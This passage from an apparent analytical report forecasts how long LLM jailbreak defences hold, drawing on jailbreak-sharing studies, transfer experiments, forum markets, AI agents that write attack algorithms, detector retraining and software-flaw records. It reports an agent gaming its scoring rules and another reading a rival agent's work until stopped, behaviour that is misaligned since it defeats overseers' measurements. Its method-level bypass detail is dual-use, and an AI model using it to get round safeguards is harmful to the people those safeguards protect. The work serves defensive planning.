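About nine in ten clusters contained fewer than nine prompts. On average, two accounts shared the prompts in one of these small clusters over 42 days, while 24 accounts shared those in a larger cluster over 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that people spread and vary a prompt when it works. But these figures measure how long people kept posting similar prompts, not how long any one prompt worked.

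Jailbreaks usually appeared on Reddit or Discord first and reached prompt-sharing websites 23 days later on average. One cluster that began on Discord took 109 days to reach websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. Its users had asked each other not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection. This is only one case, but the delay matches what the spread model predicts for a method kept private.

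Tests on dated versions of GPT-3.5 give better evidence of how long prompts worked. Shen and colleagues tried 55 prompts from the largest clusters. The prompts' average success rate was 68.5% on the March 2023 version, 67.1% on the June version and 10.3% on the November version. Many public jailbreaks therefore probably kept working for months, until one update stopped most of them. The earliest of the five most effective prompts had been online for more than 240 days. The November update was still easy to get around in some cases, because changing 10% of the words in the best remaining prompts raised their success rate from 47.7% to 85.7%.

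More recent reports suggest that jailbreaks stop working much sooner. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) examines discussions of AI on cybercrime forums from November 2022 to July 2026. After late 2024, forum users found jailbreaks for mainstream models increasingly hard to get, and those they got usually worked for only a few days to a week. Many moved to open-weight models, where old jailbreaks keep working, but complained that these models were slower and less useful.

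Improved defences probably explain part of the large drop from months to days. But the later figure comes from forum complaints, and people with a reliable method have good reason not to mention it there. A week is a reasonable starting estimate for how long a publicly shared jailbreak works on a well-maintained chatbot. A privately held one may last much longer, and the travel agency may take longer than a large lab to fix its assistant.

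### Bypasses that carry over between models

An attacker can practise on a system other than the one they want to break. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts on 13 models. To succeed, an attack had to make an agent do something harmful and, in nearly all scenarios, hide this from the user. Between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model.

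The organisers then took 2,679 successful attacks and ran each one against all 13 models. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded on 44% to 81% of tries against the others. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, succeeded on 25% to 64% of tries against other weak models, but on only 1% against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and none against Opus 4.5.

A weak defence is therefore vulnerable to almost every method that attackers discover elsewhere, while a strong one is vulnerable mainly to methods that beat other strong defences. If 20 new methods for other chatbots appear in a month and each has a 10% chance of working on the agency's assistant, the chance that at least one works is 88%. If each has a 1% chance, it is 18%. This calculation treats the methods as unrelated, so both results are somewhat too high.

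The contest probably overstated transfer, because participants could adapt an attack that had worked on one model before trying it on another. A few people also had a large influence on the results. One participant submitted all 63 attacks in the largest group of nearly identical ones, which worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, and faster for a time on some models after people found broadly effective templates. Many successes reused old methods, so the rise doesn't show that the supply of new ones was inexhaustible.

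Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, studied when a jailbreak that works on one model also works on another. They tested 10,329 prompts on 20 open-weight models and compared all 380 source-target pairs. They counted two models as similar if the same ordinary prompts were close together in both models' internal representations. A jailbreak was more likely to transfer if it worked strongly on the source model and the target model was similar. No pair of very similar models had weak transfer, though some dissimilar pairs also had strong transfer.

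The researchers also trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless questions. After this training, jailbreaks developed on the imitator worked better on the original. The targets were open-weight models, so the size of the effect on a closed commercial system is uncertain. If the method also works on closed systems, an attacker could develop most of an attack on a private imitator, and the operator would see only the last few attempts. The effective attacker-hours in the operator's logs would then be a lower limit on the actual effort.

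### The market for bypasses

Selling lets people use a method without being able to find one. Trim, the hacker behind the attack tool built on jailbroken Claude models, started by explaining jailbreaks for free, according to Maor (2026), in *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform*, a report from the security company Cato Networks. On 13 March 2026 Trim posted a tutorial on jailbreaking Claude Opus to a cybercrime forum, and another user replied in detail to confirm that the methods worked. On 21 June Trim returned with a service that scans websites for weaknesses, with free access for the first 50 testers. (Mascellino dates the first post to 31 March.)

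The 100 days between the two posts cover building and selling the product as well as spreading the method. Maor says Trim kept refining the techniques during that time, so the dates suggest that someone who maintains a method can keep it working far longer than the week forum users describe. They don't prove that the original prompts still worked in June.

Trim also recommended other models for when Claude refused, including one with its restrictions removed, to be run on a rented server. An operator's defence may therefore survive because attackers have easier targets, and it would lose that protection if the operator's product became the easiest one. Trim also told readers where to buy a Claude access key for $4, so an attacker banned ten times loses only $40 and the time it takes to start again.

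Most evidence from the forums points to a smaller and less impressive market than Maor suggests in calling Trim the leading edge of a trend. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) searched 16,106 listings on three underground forums and found 32 that involved models without safeguards. Hughes, Collier and Thomas found that forum users discussed chatbots made for crime less after early 2024, although developers kept advertising new ones until late that year. People claiming to have developed one such chatbot admitted that anybody could get the same or better results from a jailbroken ChatGPT. In 2026 the forums also had more scams, often from sellers pretending to offer cheap access to Claude.

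Sellers' claims are therefore poor evidence that a defence has failed. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* records that one forum user claimed to have bypassed Claude Fable 5's system prompt on 10 June, the day after release, but anyone can make such a claim. Prices are more informative. Hughes, Collier and Thomas suggest tracking what services charge for forbidden images as a measure of how well safeguards work. The agency could do the same with offers of improper refunds. If the price of a £50 refund falls from £30 to £5, sellers have probably found an easier way to get it.

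### AI agents that design attacks

Machines can already repeat and rephrase prompts easily. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents also wrote new attack algorithms, which are programs that search for text that makes a model misbehave. The agents started with 33 earlier methods and their results. In each of about 100 rounds, an agent wrote a new method, ran it with a fixed amount of computing and studied the score.

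Against an open-weight safety classifier from OpenAI, the best new method succeeded on 80% of 40 test requests, and the best earlier method on 48%. Agents also developed methods on three unrelated small models and then applied them to Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection. The best of these methods succeeded every time, while the best earlier method succeeded 82% of the time even after automatic tuning.

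These attacks require access to the target's internal calculations, which outsiders have only for open-weight models. The search method carried over to Meta-SecAlign, but it still had to run on the target itself. The results are therefore direct evidence of the risk to applications built on open weights, but weaker evidence about how quickly an agent could break a closed chatbot.

The experiment also measured how much the agents depended on other people's work. The main score was a loss, which is lower when the model is closer to producing the text the attacker wants. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a best loss of 0.12 when it started with all 33 earlier methods and 2.12 when it started with only one. For GPT-5.5 the figures were 1.06 and 6.03. Both agents still had internet access when they started with one method, and Opus found another published method online, so the losses might have been higher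 without that access.

Most of the improvement came from combining and tuning known methods, and new ideas were rare. A public library of attacks therefore helps machines in much the same way that forums help people. For the same reason, published research and leaked methods can raise the hazard for a defence they don't mention.

Many agents working at once will repeat each other's work, as people do. The two best agents, Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6, independently had the same idea. In another run, GPT-5.5 noticed that a Claude agent was using the same processors, looked at its solutions and tried to build on them, until the researchers stopped it. But two Opus runs against the OpenAI classifier produced very different methods, so a second copy of the same agent can still find something new.

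Some machine hours don't produce better attacks. Late in one run, the Opus agent stopped improving its method and began exploiting the scoring rules, for example by using a longer attack text than allowed. Its training score rose sharply, but the gains didn't carry over to the held-out test.

### Why cheap attempts raise the hazard

As machines do more of the attacking, a defence's weekly chance of failing can rise even if the defence and the number of human attackers stay the same. Suppose the agency faces 50 effective hours of human attack a week, and machines add the equivalent of another 10 at launch. If the machines' contribution quadruples every year and the discovery rate stays at one per 2,200 effective hours, the hazard grows as follows.

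| Time since launch | Human hours a week | Machine work, in equivalent hours | Weekly hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 50 | 10 | 2.7% |
| One year | 50 | 40 | 4.1% |
| Two years | 50 | 160 | 9.5% |

The fourfold growth is an assumption, and the agency should replace it with the growth in automated attempts in its own logs, after removing repeats. Average hazard falls over time because weak defences fail first, but growth in automated attacks counteracts this, so a defence that has lasted two years may still be in more danger than it was at launch. A filter that isn't retrained also tends to catch fewer attacks as attackers change their methods.

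Defenders can run the same agents before release, while they have time to repair what the agents find. The developer of a closed model can also use the model's internal calculations, which outsiders can't see. *Claudini* argues that surviving this kind of automated attack should be the minimum standard for any new defence. That seems reasonable, since the agents' methods are public and an attacker could start with them on the first day.

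How much the defender gains depends on how quickly the search runs out of new flaws. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) models the rate of discovering software flaws as falling by a power law. If the rate were inversely proportional to the hours already spent, searching for 1,000 hours and repairing every flaw found would leave attackers with a tenth of the discovery rate that 100 hours would. But this holds only while attackers use similar tools. In the same model, the simplest type of fuzzer found nothing new after a few months, while three more sophisticated types were still finding flaws ten years later.

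A long automated test without a bypass may therefore mean only that the agent has stopped trying new kinds of attack. The agency would learn more by giving half the budget to a different agent or a human team and comparing the flaws each one finds. But if two agents trained on the same published attacks find nearly the same flaws, the capture-recapture formula will give a low estimate of how many remain, even though both may have missed the same ones.

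## Repair, and how much of the time a defence protects

When the travel agency blocks a method of getting improper refunds, its defences hold again until someone starts using another method. A defence that its operator keeps repairing therefore has a series of lifetimes, one after each fix. To plan, the agency needs to know what share of the time its defences hold.

### The protected share of time

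Suppose that, on average, a new bypass comes into use 14 days after the last fix, and the agency needs another three days to stop it. The protected share of time is

protected share = mean time to bypass ÷ (mean time to bypass + mean repair time)

Here the defence protects the application 14/17 of the time, or 82%. Doubling the time to bypass or halving the repair time would each raise this to 90% (28/31 and 14/15.5, which are equal).

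Doubling the time to bypass roughly halves the number of bypasses a year. Halving the repair time leaves that number almost unchanged but stops each method before it has spread as far. On the adoption curve for the agency's refund method, users collect about 150 improper refunds in the first 19 days, but only about 8 in the first 9.5. When a method spreads like this, halving a long repair time prevents far more loss than halving the number of bypasses. With a repair time of three days, the difference would be small because hardly anybody would have the method yet.

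Repair time starts when a bypass comes into use, which is usually before the operator knows about it. In the agency's case, 19 days passed between the forum post on day 40 and the block on day 59. If the agency noticed the bypass only on day 55, its records would show a repair time of four days and defences that held for 93% of the 59 days, when the true figure was 68%.

The formula uses means because protected time adds up over many fixes. The share of time protected is the same whether every fix holds for 14 days or half hold for one day and half for 27. Uncertainty about the defence as a whole, however, changes the expected share. If an untested defence is equally likely to fail every two days or every 26, the mean is still 14 days, but the expected share is the average of 40% and 90%, or 65%.

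The formula also assumes that nobody starts using a second bypass while the agency is still repairing the first. If bypasses arrive independently, one every M days on average, and each takes R days to repair, the share of time with none in use is e^(−R/M). With M = 14 and R = 3, this gives 81%, which is close enough to the simple formula's result. For a weak defence with a new bypass every two days and repairs that take a week, the simple formula gives 22% and the corrected one gives 3%.

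### The steps of a repair

A repair starts with detection. The agency might learn of a bypass from its refund accounts, a forum, a bounty report or a conversation that a classifier flagged. In June 2026 Anthropic announced a team to monitor its main channels around the clock for jailbreak reports. If detection takes two of the three days the agency needs for a repair, even an instant fix would raise the share of time protected only to 14/16, or 88%, so the agency could not reach 90% by speeding up the fix alone.

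Staff then have to reproduce the bypass, running it several times because a model's answers vary. They also need to find out which part of the defence failed and what else the method can do. If they skip this work, they may fix only the example in the report and leave the underlying weakness open.

The next step is a temporary block, such as a filter for the known wording, a ban on the accounts involved or a pause on refunds. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic plans to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms the severity. A filter for exact wording takes minutes to write, but small changes to the prompt may get around it, as they did with many of the ChatGPT jailbreaks of 2023.

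A lasting fix usually requires retraining on examples of the attack method and its variations. Operators mostly retrain a separate classifier, since retraining a large model is slow and expensive. An agency that rents its model from a developer can't retrain the model, but it can retrain its own classifier.

Before releasing a repair, the operator has to check that it stops the attack and measure how many legitimate requests it blocks. Testers find few bypasses, so there are few repairs to learn from. Clymer and colleagues suggest learning more from each repair by creating many variations of a newly found jailbreak and giving each variation to a different member of the red team. The results show whether the repair stops the whole family of attacks or just the original.

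### Detectors that go out of date

A classifier can become less effective even if nobody targets it, because the jailbreaks in circulation change. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly this happens in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*. They collected about 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones, dated from February to December 2023, and trained a detector on the first month's data. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. Someone trying jailbreaks from the collection at random would have needed about 500 attempts to get one past the detector at first, and about 18 by the end.

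Regular retraining prevented nearly all of this decline. Piet and colleagues retrained the detector every week on the new prompts, using its own classifications as labels. At a threshold that wrongly flagged one harmless prompt in 1,000, the retrained detector missed 0.3% of jailbreaks over the whole period, while the fixed one missed about 4%. Having people label every prompt would have brought no further improvement.

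Retraining the detector on its own labels worked because it could already label most new jailbreaks correctly. It helped much less when Piet and colleagues started the detector with only one week of human labels. At a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, that detector caught 97.3% of jailbreaks with weekly retraining, 95.6% with monthly retraining and 95.5% with no retraining. With weekly retraining on human labels, it still caught 99.8%. An operator should therefore spend its labelling budget on a good starting set, and then retrain often.

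The data probably make the task look easier than it is. About 3,000 of the jailbreak prompts are simulated. Piet and colleagues took 76 jailbreaks from a website where users voted on them, drew ten a day according to their total votes or how fast those votes were rising, and added a different harmful question to each. The same wordings kept recurring, which gave the detector plenty of time to learn them. The study also assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector or adapt to it. Attackers who test their prompts against a filter before using them, as many now do, could make it outdated much faster.

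Even without adaptation, the retrained detector caught only 10% and 14% of the prompts that produced harmful answers in two types of machine-generated jailbreak absent from the training data. A detector labels the new attacks it misses as harmless, so retraining on its own labels won't correct the mistake.

Piet and colleagues therefore tested a second method that starts from the model's answers. When an answer looks harmful, the system replaces the harmful question in the user's prompt with ten others and counts how many different kinds of harm appear in the answers. If there are at least five, the prompt is probably a universal jailbreak. This method caught 51% and 79% of the same new attacks. It wrongly flagged about 1% of harmless prompts, ten times the rate of the retrained detector, so it is better suited to alerting staff than to blocking users. It could shorten detection, which is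 often the longest part of a repair.

### Learning from a few examples

Weekly retraining needs a steady supply of new prompts, but after a first report the agency may have only one or two. *Rapid Response* (2024) tested whether that is enough. In its most successful method, a language model generates many variations of the few jailbreaks observed, and the developer trains a guard model on these variations to screen users' requests. With this guard, similar jailbreaks and some new ones succeeded much less often, while refusals of harmless requests rose modestly. The variations were important for catching attacks that differed from the original examples.

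Training of this kind shortens the time between a confirmed report and a lasting fix. It doesn't help against a bypass that nobody has reported, so its effect on the share of time a defence protects depends on how long bypasses stay hidden. If a fraudster uses a method in secret for 20 days, cutting retraining from two days to two hours reduces the total time the method works by less than a tenth.

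Another way to lengthen the time to bypass is to interrupt an automated search before it succeeds. The defence links similar queries and judges them as a group. It does this across all accounts because an attacker can spread a search over many accounts. Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, found that linking queries reduced the success rates of two standard automated attacks from 77% to 0% and from 80% to 9%. Attacks adapted to the defence succeeded up to 100% of the time. One adapted attack was tested with the defender's own settings, a worst case for the defence, but the results are still a good reason not to base a forecast on the 0%.

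### How quickly a developer has to act

Whether three days is a short repair time depends on how long an attacker needs to do harm. Clymer and colleagues built an "uplift model" to estimate how much an AI assistant adds to the risk of a large-scale harm, and how much of that added risk its safeguards remove. The model covers novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend.

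The developer first has a red team try to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests. For each tester, it plots the number of requests answered against the time spent getting past the safeguards. These evasion-cost curves include time lost to account bans. To keep the test running, the developer doesn't ban anyone, but tells testers when it would have done so and adds the time they would have needed to get a new account.

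The model then combines the curves with experts' estimates of how long a project takes and how long people are willing to work on it. Let p(t) be the chance that a novice has succeeded after spending time t, f(t) the distribution of the time novices are willing to spend, a the number of attempts a year and D the damage from each success. The expected damage per year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

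Safeguards enter through p(t). If a novice makes Q requests a day, r requests take r/Q days with an unprotected assistant. With safeguards, the novice needs a further E(r) days to get them answered, where E(r) comes from the evasion-cost curves. The chance of success is the same as before but arrives later:

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

In an invented example, 20 novices a year start a dangerous project that needs 100 requests, made at one a day. Only those who finish can succeed, and each has a 10% chance. Getting past the safeguards adds half a day to each request.

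| Situation | Time to finish | Novices who keep going that long | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 300 days | 5% | 0.1 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 100 days | 50% | 1.0 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 150 days | 20% | 0.4 |

The assistant adds 0.9 successes a year without safeguards and 0.3 with them. An attacker has to find a universal jailbreak only once, so it would remove most of the extra 50 days and raise the risk almost to the level without safeguards.

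The risk would not rise as soon as a universal jailbreak appeared. To estimate the delay, Clymer and colleagues simulated many deployments in which novices started at random times and the jailbreak appeared partway through. Novices who were already working kept their progress and continued at the faster rate the jailbreak allowed. The risk took three months to cross the threshold, which gave time to respond to the hypothetical developer, whose procedures allowed one month for correcting a dangerous deployment.

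These figures are only as reliable as the assumptions behind them.

| Figure | Use in the argument | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | Shortest attempt that can cause large-scale harm | An assumption, for experts to check |
| Three answers a day | Most that a novice can use | Experts' judgement |
| 24 hours | Longest wait between updates to the models | The developer's procedures |
| Three months | Delay before risk crosses the threshold | Illustrative parameters in the simulation |
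| One month | Time allowed for correcting the deployment | Chosen arbitrarily, as Clymer and colleagues acknowledge |

The three-month delay also depends on the assumption that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people attempt the project or when they start. That seems optimistic, since news of a working method could attract people who would not otherwise have tried. If the number of attempts doubled, the risk would cross the threshold sooner. However, the simulation is pessimistic in giving every novice the jailbreak from the first day, since real methods take time to spread.

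The three months begin when the jailbreak appears, but the one month begins when the developer identifies the growing risk, so the developer has about two months to notice it. That is plenty of time for a method posted on Reddit, but one group of jailbreaks in 2023 stayed on Discord for more than three months before reaching other sites.

The model also assumes that novices ask the same questions in the same order as they would ask an unprotected assistant, and that time is the only thing the assistant changes. Clymer and colleagues say that some of their assumptions are false but that a developer can compensate by choosing conservative values. They also warn that overly conservative estimates would amount to crying wolf. The model is probably most useful for finding out which estimate affects the result most, and much less reliable as a source of absolute risk figures.

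### Harms that need only a few requests

This argument for a one-month limit doesn't work for harms that need only a few requests. If one answer is enough, the attacker can finish within minutes of finding a bypass, so the developer has no time to respond and even a fix the next day comes too late. The assumption that every successful attempt takes at least two weeks is then false. Clymer and colleagues leave such harms as an open problem.

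Faster repair raises the protected share, which can greatly delay an attacker. Suppose an attacker needs 30 days of access to an unprotected assistant, can pause and resume the work, and learns of every bypass as soon as it comes into use. With a protected share of 82%, the defences are down 18% of the time, so the project takes about 170 days. Raising the share to 90% extends that to 310 days, and many attackers would give up before then.

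An attacker who needs one hour can finish during almost any bypass. If repair times are exponentially distributed with a mean of three days, 99% of bypasses last at least an hour, and halving the mean lowers this only to 97%. For quick harms, the operator should therefore forecast the time to the first bypass and the number of bypasses a year, and give little weight to the share of time the defence protects.

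The agency's improper refunds happen quickly, since each needs only one successful conversation. But they are small, and many can be reversed, unlike an answer that someone has already read. The agency can accept some losses while it works on a repair, and holding each payment for three days would let it cancel many of the refunds it later found to be improper.

### What repairs cost users

A fix that blocks a bypass may also block legitimate requests that resemble it, as the June repair to Fable 5 blocked routine coding. These wrongful refusals can add up over repeated fixes. Suppose the agency's assistant refuses 0.2% of legitimate requests, the agency will accept at most 0.5%, and each fix adds 0.03 percentage points. Ten fixes would bring the assistant to that limit. If each version of the defence lasts 14 days before it is bypassed and each repair takes three days, this would happen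 after about 170 days.

This changes the comparison between the two ways of reaching a 90% protected share. If the agency doubles the time to bypass, it needs a fix every 31 days and reaches the limit after 310 days, whereas if it halves the repair time, it needs a fix every 15.5 days and reaches the limit after 155. Faster repairs reduce the loss from each bypass, but they don't reduce the number of fixes that users have to put up with.

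An operator can also start with a very strict defence and relax it later, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). At launch, Anthropic diverted almost all biology queries to a weaker model, which affected people who wanted help with lab results, symptoms or schoolwork. It argued that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months.

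On 7 August Anthropic introduced a new classifier that reduced these switches to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. To train the classifier, Anthropic rewrote the rules that separate permitted topics from blocked ones, asked internal and external experts for comments, and created new training data. Fable 5 still declined requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so biologists couldn't use it for professional research or drug development.

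The change shows that retraining can undo much of the harm that a broad block does to users. Its effect on the defence's expected lifetime is less clear, because Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught dangerous and dual-use requests (those that could serve good or harmful purposes) but gave no figure for how hard it was to get past. The new classifier also has a narrower safety margin, which leaves attackers less to overcome. A forecaster should therefore start a new observation on 7 August and not assume that the earlier record applies to the relaxed defence.

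### When repair fails or isn't possible

An operator may record a repair that didn't work. A researcher says that a jailbreak still worked on Claude in November, after Anthropic had marked it "resolved", and iGuRu.gr reports that it is called Inception. CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) used the same name in April 2025 for a jailbreak that affected several AI services. If the two are the same method, it still worked almost 19 months after a public warning. The shared name suggests that the prompts were the same but doesn't prove it.

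Even a few failed repairs can greatly reduce protection. Suppose nine in ten of the agency's fixes work after three days, but the tenth fails without anyone noticing and leaves the bypass open for 120 days in all. The mean repair time rises from three days to 14.7, and the protected share falls from 82% to 49%. If the agency reran all its old attacks every week, it would find the failed fix within seven days. If a second repair took another three days, the protected share would rise to about 78%. These reruns cost very little, so they are probably one of the cheapest ways to improve a defence.

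A developer can't recall open weights, so once somebody has shared a copy without safeguards, the repair time is infinite and the protected share falls towards zero over time. Releasing a safer version later doesn't help, because attackers can keep using the old one. The remaining option is to make the harm more difficult to cause or less damaging, for example by fixing weaknesses in the computer systems that attackers would target. In the uplift model, such measures lower the chance that an attempt succeeds or the damage done if it does.

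A developer that hosts its own model can still restrict access when it has no fix. It can require proof of identity, limit some capabilities to approved users, switch off one function or withdraw the whole product. This option makes the one-month limit in Clymer and colleagues' safety case credible, because the developer can meet the limit even if nobody knows how to stop the attack.

Restricting access limits the damage without extending the defence's useful lifetime. Suppose the agency takes two days to detect a bypass and a third day to fix it, and switches off automatic refunds on that third day. The assistant is then exposed for two days in every 17 instead of three, or 12% of the time instead of 18%. But customers can't get automatic refunds on the third day, so the assistant is still both protected and fully useful 82% of the time.

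In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety and security measures could keep pace with development, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that developers need to slow down enough to proceed safely, but that halting AI development altogether would be neither feasible nor desirable.

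The pause keeps the public from attacking models the company has not yet released, but it doesn't repair the models already in public use, whose defences still need maintenance.

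## Lifetimes in software, cryptography and copy protection

Public attacks on LLM defences go back only to late 2022, and few of the recorded lifetimes are complete. Software security, cryptography and copy protection have much longer records, which a forecaster can use as reference classes, meaning sets of past cases that provide a starting estimate for a new one. The estimate depends heavily on the class chosen, because typical lifetimes range from a few days for some protected games to two decades for the mathematics behind encryption.

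Many of the software records give the lifetime of a single flaw, from the day it enters a program to the day somebody reports it. A whole defence fails when anybody finds any of its flaws, which can happen within days even if most of them stay hidden for years.

### Whether software flaws run out

In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long put security first. They took 140 security flaws reported over 7.5 years and searched old source code to find when each had entered. They found that 87 were already in the first version they studied, from May 1998. It took 2.6 years for half of those 87 to be found. The true median is longer, because this figure leaves out the unknown number of flaws still undiscovered.

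Over the same period, somebody reported a new flaw in OpenBSD every 20 days on average. A forecaster who took 2.6 years as the time between failures would overestimate it by a factor of nearly 50.

Reports of old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. A fitted curve put the rate at one every 20 days at the start and one every 42 days at the end. Ozment and Schechter also estimated that people had found 67.6% of the original flaws. This figure is less reliable because the curve they fitted keeps rising and so implies no fixed total. The reports also don't show how many people were looking, so some of the decline could be due to falling interest.

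Rescorla's earlier paper, *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, was more pessimistic, finding that the data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery over long periods. Ozment and Schechter replied that the database behind that result did not reliably record when flaws entered the software. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, later extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added nine years of data on the browser Firefox. Both became more secure with time, although newer code was not necessarily better. The evidence now favours the view that flaws in old code slowly run out.

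OpenBSD's flaws could run out because at least 61% of the lines in its last version were unchanged from the first. LLM applications change much faster. A new model replaces everything the old one learned, and retraining a classifier may reopen an old weakness, so an operator can't count on the number of flaws shrinking. But one round of retraining can also stop a whole family of bypasses.

### The quiet period after a release

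*Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) measured how long new software lasts before someone discloses its first exploitable flaw. Across 700 releases of 38 popular products, the median was 110 days, and times ranged from one day to over three years.

In 62% of releases, the wait from release to the first flaw was longer than the wait from the first flaw to the second, and the median ratio of the two waits was 1.54. Clark and colleagues call this the honeymoon effect and attribute it mainly to attackers needing time to learn a new product. Engineers usually expect the first wait to be the shortest, because the easiest bugs should turn up first.

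The effect is moderate. If flaws turned up at a constant rate, the first wait would be longer than the second in half of all releases. Some of the difference may come from companies disclosing several flaws together, which shortens the second wait even if nobody has learned anything.

However, familiarity with the code does seem to matter. Of the first flaws found, 77% also affected earlier versions, so attackers may have known the code already. The ratio of the wait for the first flaw to the wait for the second was almost twice as high for flaws in new code as for inherited ones. Some releases contained a flaw that was public before launch. Counting these cases eliminates the honeymoon, reducing the median wait for the first flaw from 110 days to 83 and the median ratio from 1.54 to 1.0.

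A forecaster should not expect a famous chatbot to last 110 days before its first bypass. Researchers bypassed Claude Fable 5's defences within three days of release, and UK AISI's testers needed six hours to bypass GPT-5.5's. Attackers can start by typing ordinary sentences instead of studying unfamiliar code, and many have practised on the previous model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had no honeymoon because a public jailbreak for its predecessor could bypass it at launch.

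Attackers may still need a short time to learn a system, which could be one reason nobody passed all eight levels of Anthropic's 2025 demo before the sixth day. The travel agency's assistant runs on a rented model that attackers know well, so they would need time to learn only the agency's own instructions, filters and tools.

### Flaws that attackers keep secret

A zero-day is a software flaw with no public fix. In the RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) examined 207 zero-day exploits, programs that take advantage of such flaws. A private group had collected the exploits between 2002 and 2016.

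The group's exploits lasted an average of 6.9 years from when it found the flaw until the flaw became public, and the likely range for that average is 5.4 to 8.8 years. A quarter lasted less than 1.5 years and a quarter more than 9.5. If lifetimes follow the exponential curve the study used to estimate the average, the median is about 4.8 years.

Ablon and Bogart also measured how often outsiders found and disclosed the same flaws. The median was 5.76% of the stock in a year and 0.87% in 90 days, and the total over all 14 years was 40%. The yearly rate is hard to reconcile with the mean lifetime of 6.9 years, since exponential lifetimes with that mean would make about 13.5% of flaws public each year. One reason may be that a median over one-year periods gives little weight to a few years with many disclosures.

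Other data suggest faster rediscovery. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found that at least two people had independently discovered 12.7% of more than 2,600 flaws. The rate was 10.8% for the browser Chrome and 21.9% for Android phones. For both products, over 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the original disclosure, so other people are unusually likely to find a flaw that someone has just found.

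Practitioners disagree about the lifetimes too. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* quotes a member of the security industry who put the average lifetime closer to one year and the maximum at three. RAND's group may just have been good at finding obscure flaws. Seven exploits that it bought from outsiders and that later became public lasted only 1.4 years on average. In *Zero Days Thousands Of Nights*, a talk about the study, Ablon (2017) cautioned that the results apply only to similar collections of exploits.

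Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that RAND measured how often flaws became public, while critics of government stockpiles worry about rivals who find the same flaws and keep them secret. Similarly, even if nobody publishes a fraudster's method of attacking the travel agency, a second fraudster may be using it.

The exploit lifetimes RAND measured are probably an upper limit for secret bypasses of a hosted LLM. An LLM operator receives every prompt and can search old logs once it knows what to look for, whereas a software company can't see what happens on its customers' computers. Exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that most of their exploits stop working because the code changes, rather than because someone rediscovers the flaw. Hosted models change often, and an update can stop a secret jailbreak that the model's developer never knew about. A fraudster who rarely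 uses a bypass might keep it working for months, but 6.9 years would be very unusual.

### From disclosure to attack

Once a software flaw is public, developers try to fix it before attackers use it. In *The Secret Life of CVEs*, Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues (2023) studied flaws in the CVE list, a public catalogue of security weaknesses. Across 9,800 software projects, the median time from a flaw's first public appearance to the last related change in the code was 34 days, and a flaw had a 20% chance of remaining unfixed after 150 days. These figures exclude fixes that took over a year, so they understate how long fixes take.

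Attackers are often quicker, but they ignore most flaws. Przymus and colleagues cite a finding by Householder and colleagues that 75% of flaws had a public exploit within 28 days. That figure must cover only flaws that eventually had a public exploit, because Householder's team found public exploit code for just 4% of all listed flaws within a year.

Attackers have also become faster. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, estimated that the average time from a patch to the first known attack fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five days in 2023. The average excludes flaws that attackers never exploited and those they exploited before the patch.

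A published jailbreak prompt is already a working attack, whereas RAND's group needed a median of 22 days to turn a known software flaw into a working exploit. Repairs can also reach users faster, because an operator can update a hosted model for everybody at once, while software users have to install each patch. Forecasters therefore shouldn't apply the software delays directly to LLMs. The agency can expect attacks within hours of a forum post, and they will continue until it repairs the defence.

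### Why long testing helps so slowly

Testing and repair should make any system harder to break, but large systems improve slowly. Their failure rate after t hours of testing and fixing is often proportional to 1/t. The engineer Adams measured this pattern in IBM's mainframe operating systems, and *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species* (Brady, Anderson and Ball, 1999) showed how it can arise.

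Suppose a flaw causes x failures per hour of testing until somebody fixes it. The chance that it is still there after t hours is e^(−xt), so its expected contribution to the failure rate is x·e^(−xt). Adding up all the flaws gives the total failure rate:

E(t) = x₁e^(−x₁t) + x₂e^(−x₂t) + …

Testing a system with a single flaw reduces its expected failure rate exponentially. A large system has flaws that cause failures at very different rates. After t hours, testers have found nearly all the flaws that cause failures much more often than once every t hours, and flaws that cause them much less often hardly ever matter. Most of the remaining failures therefore come from flaws that cause a failure about once every t hours.

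If the flaws are spread evenly across orders of magnitude, their density at size x is k/x, where k is a constant. The sum then becomes

E(t) = ∫ x · (k/x) · e^(−xt) dx = k/t

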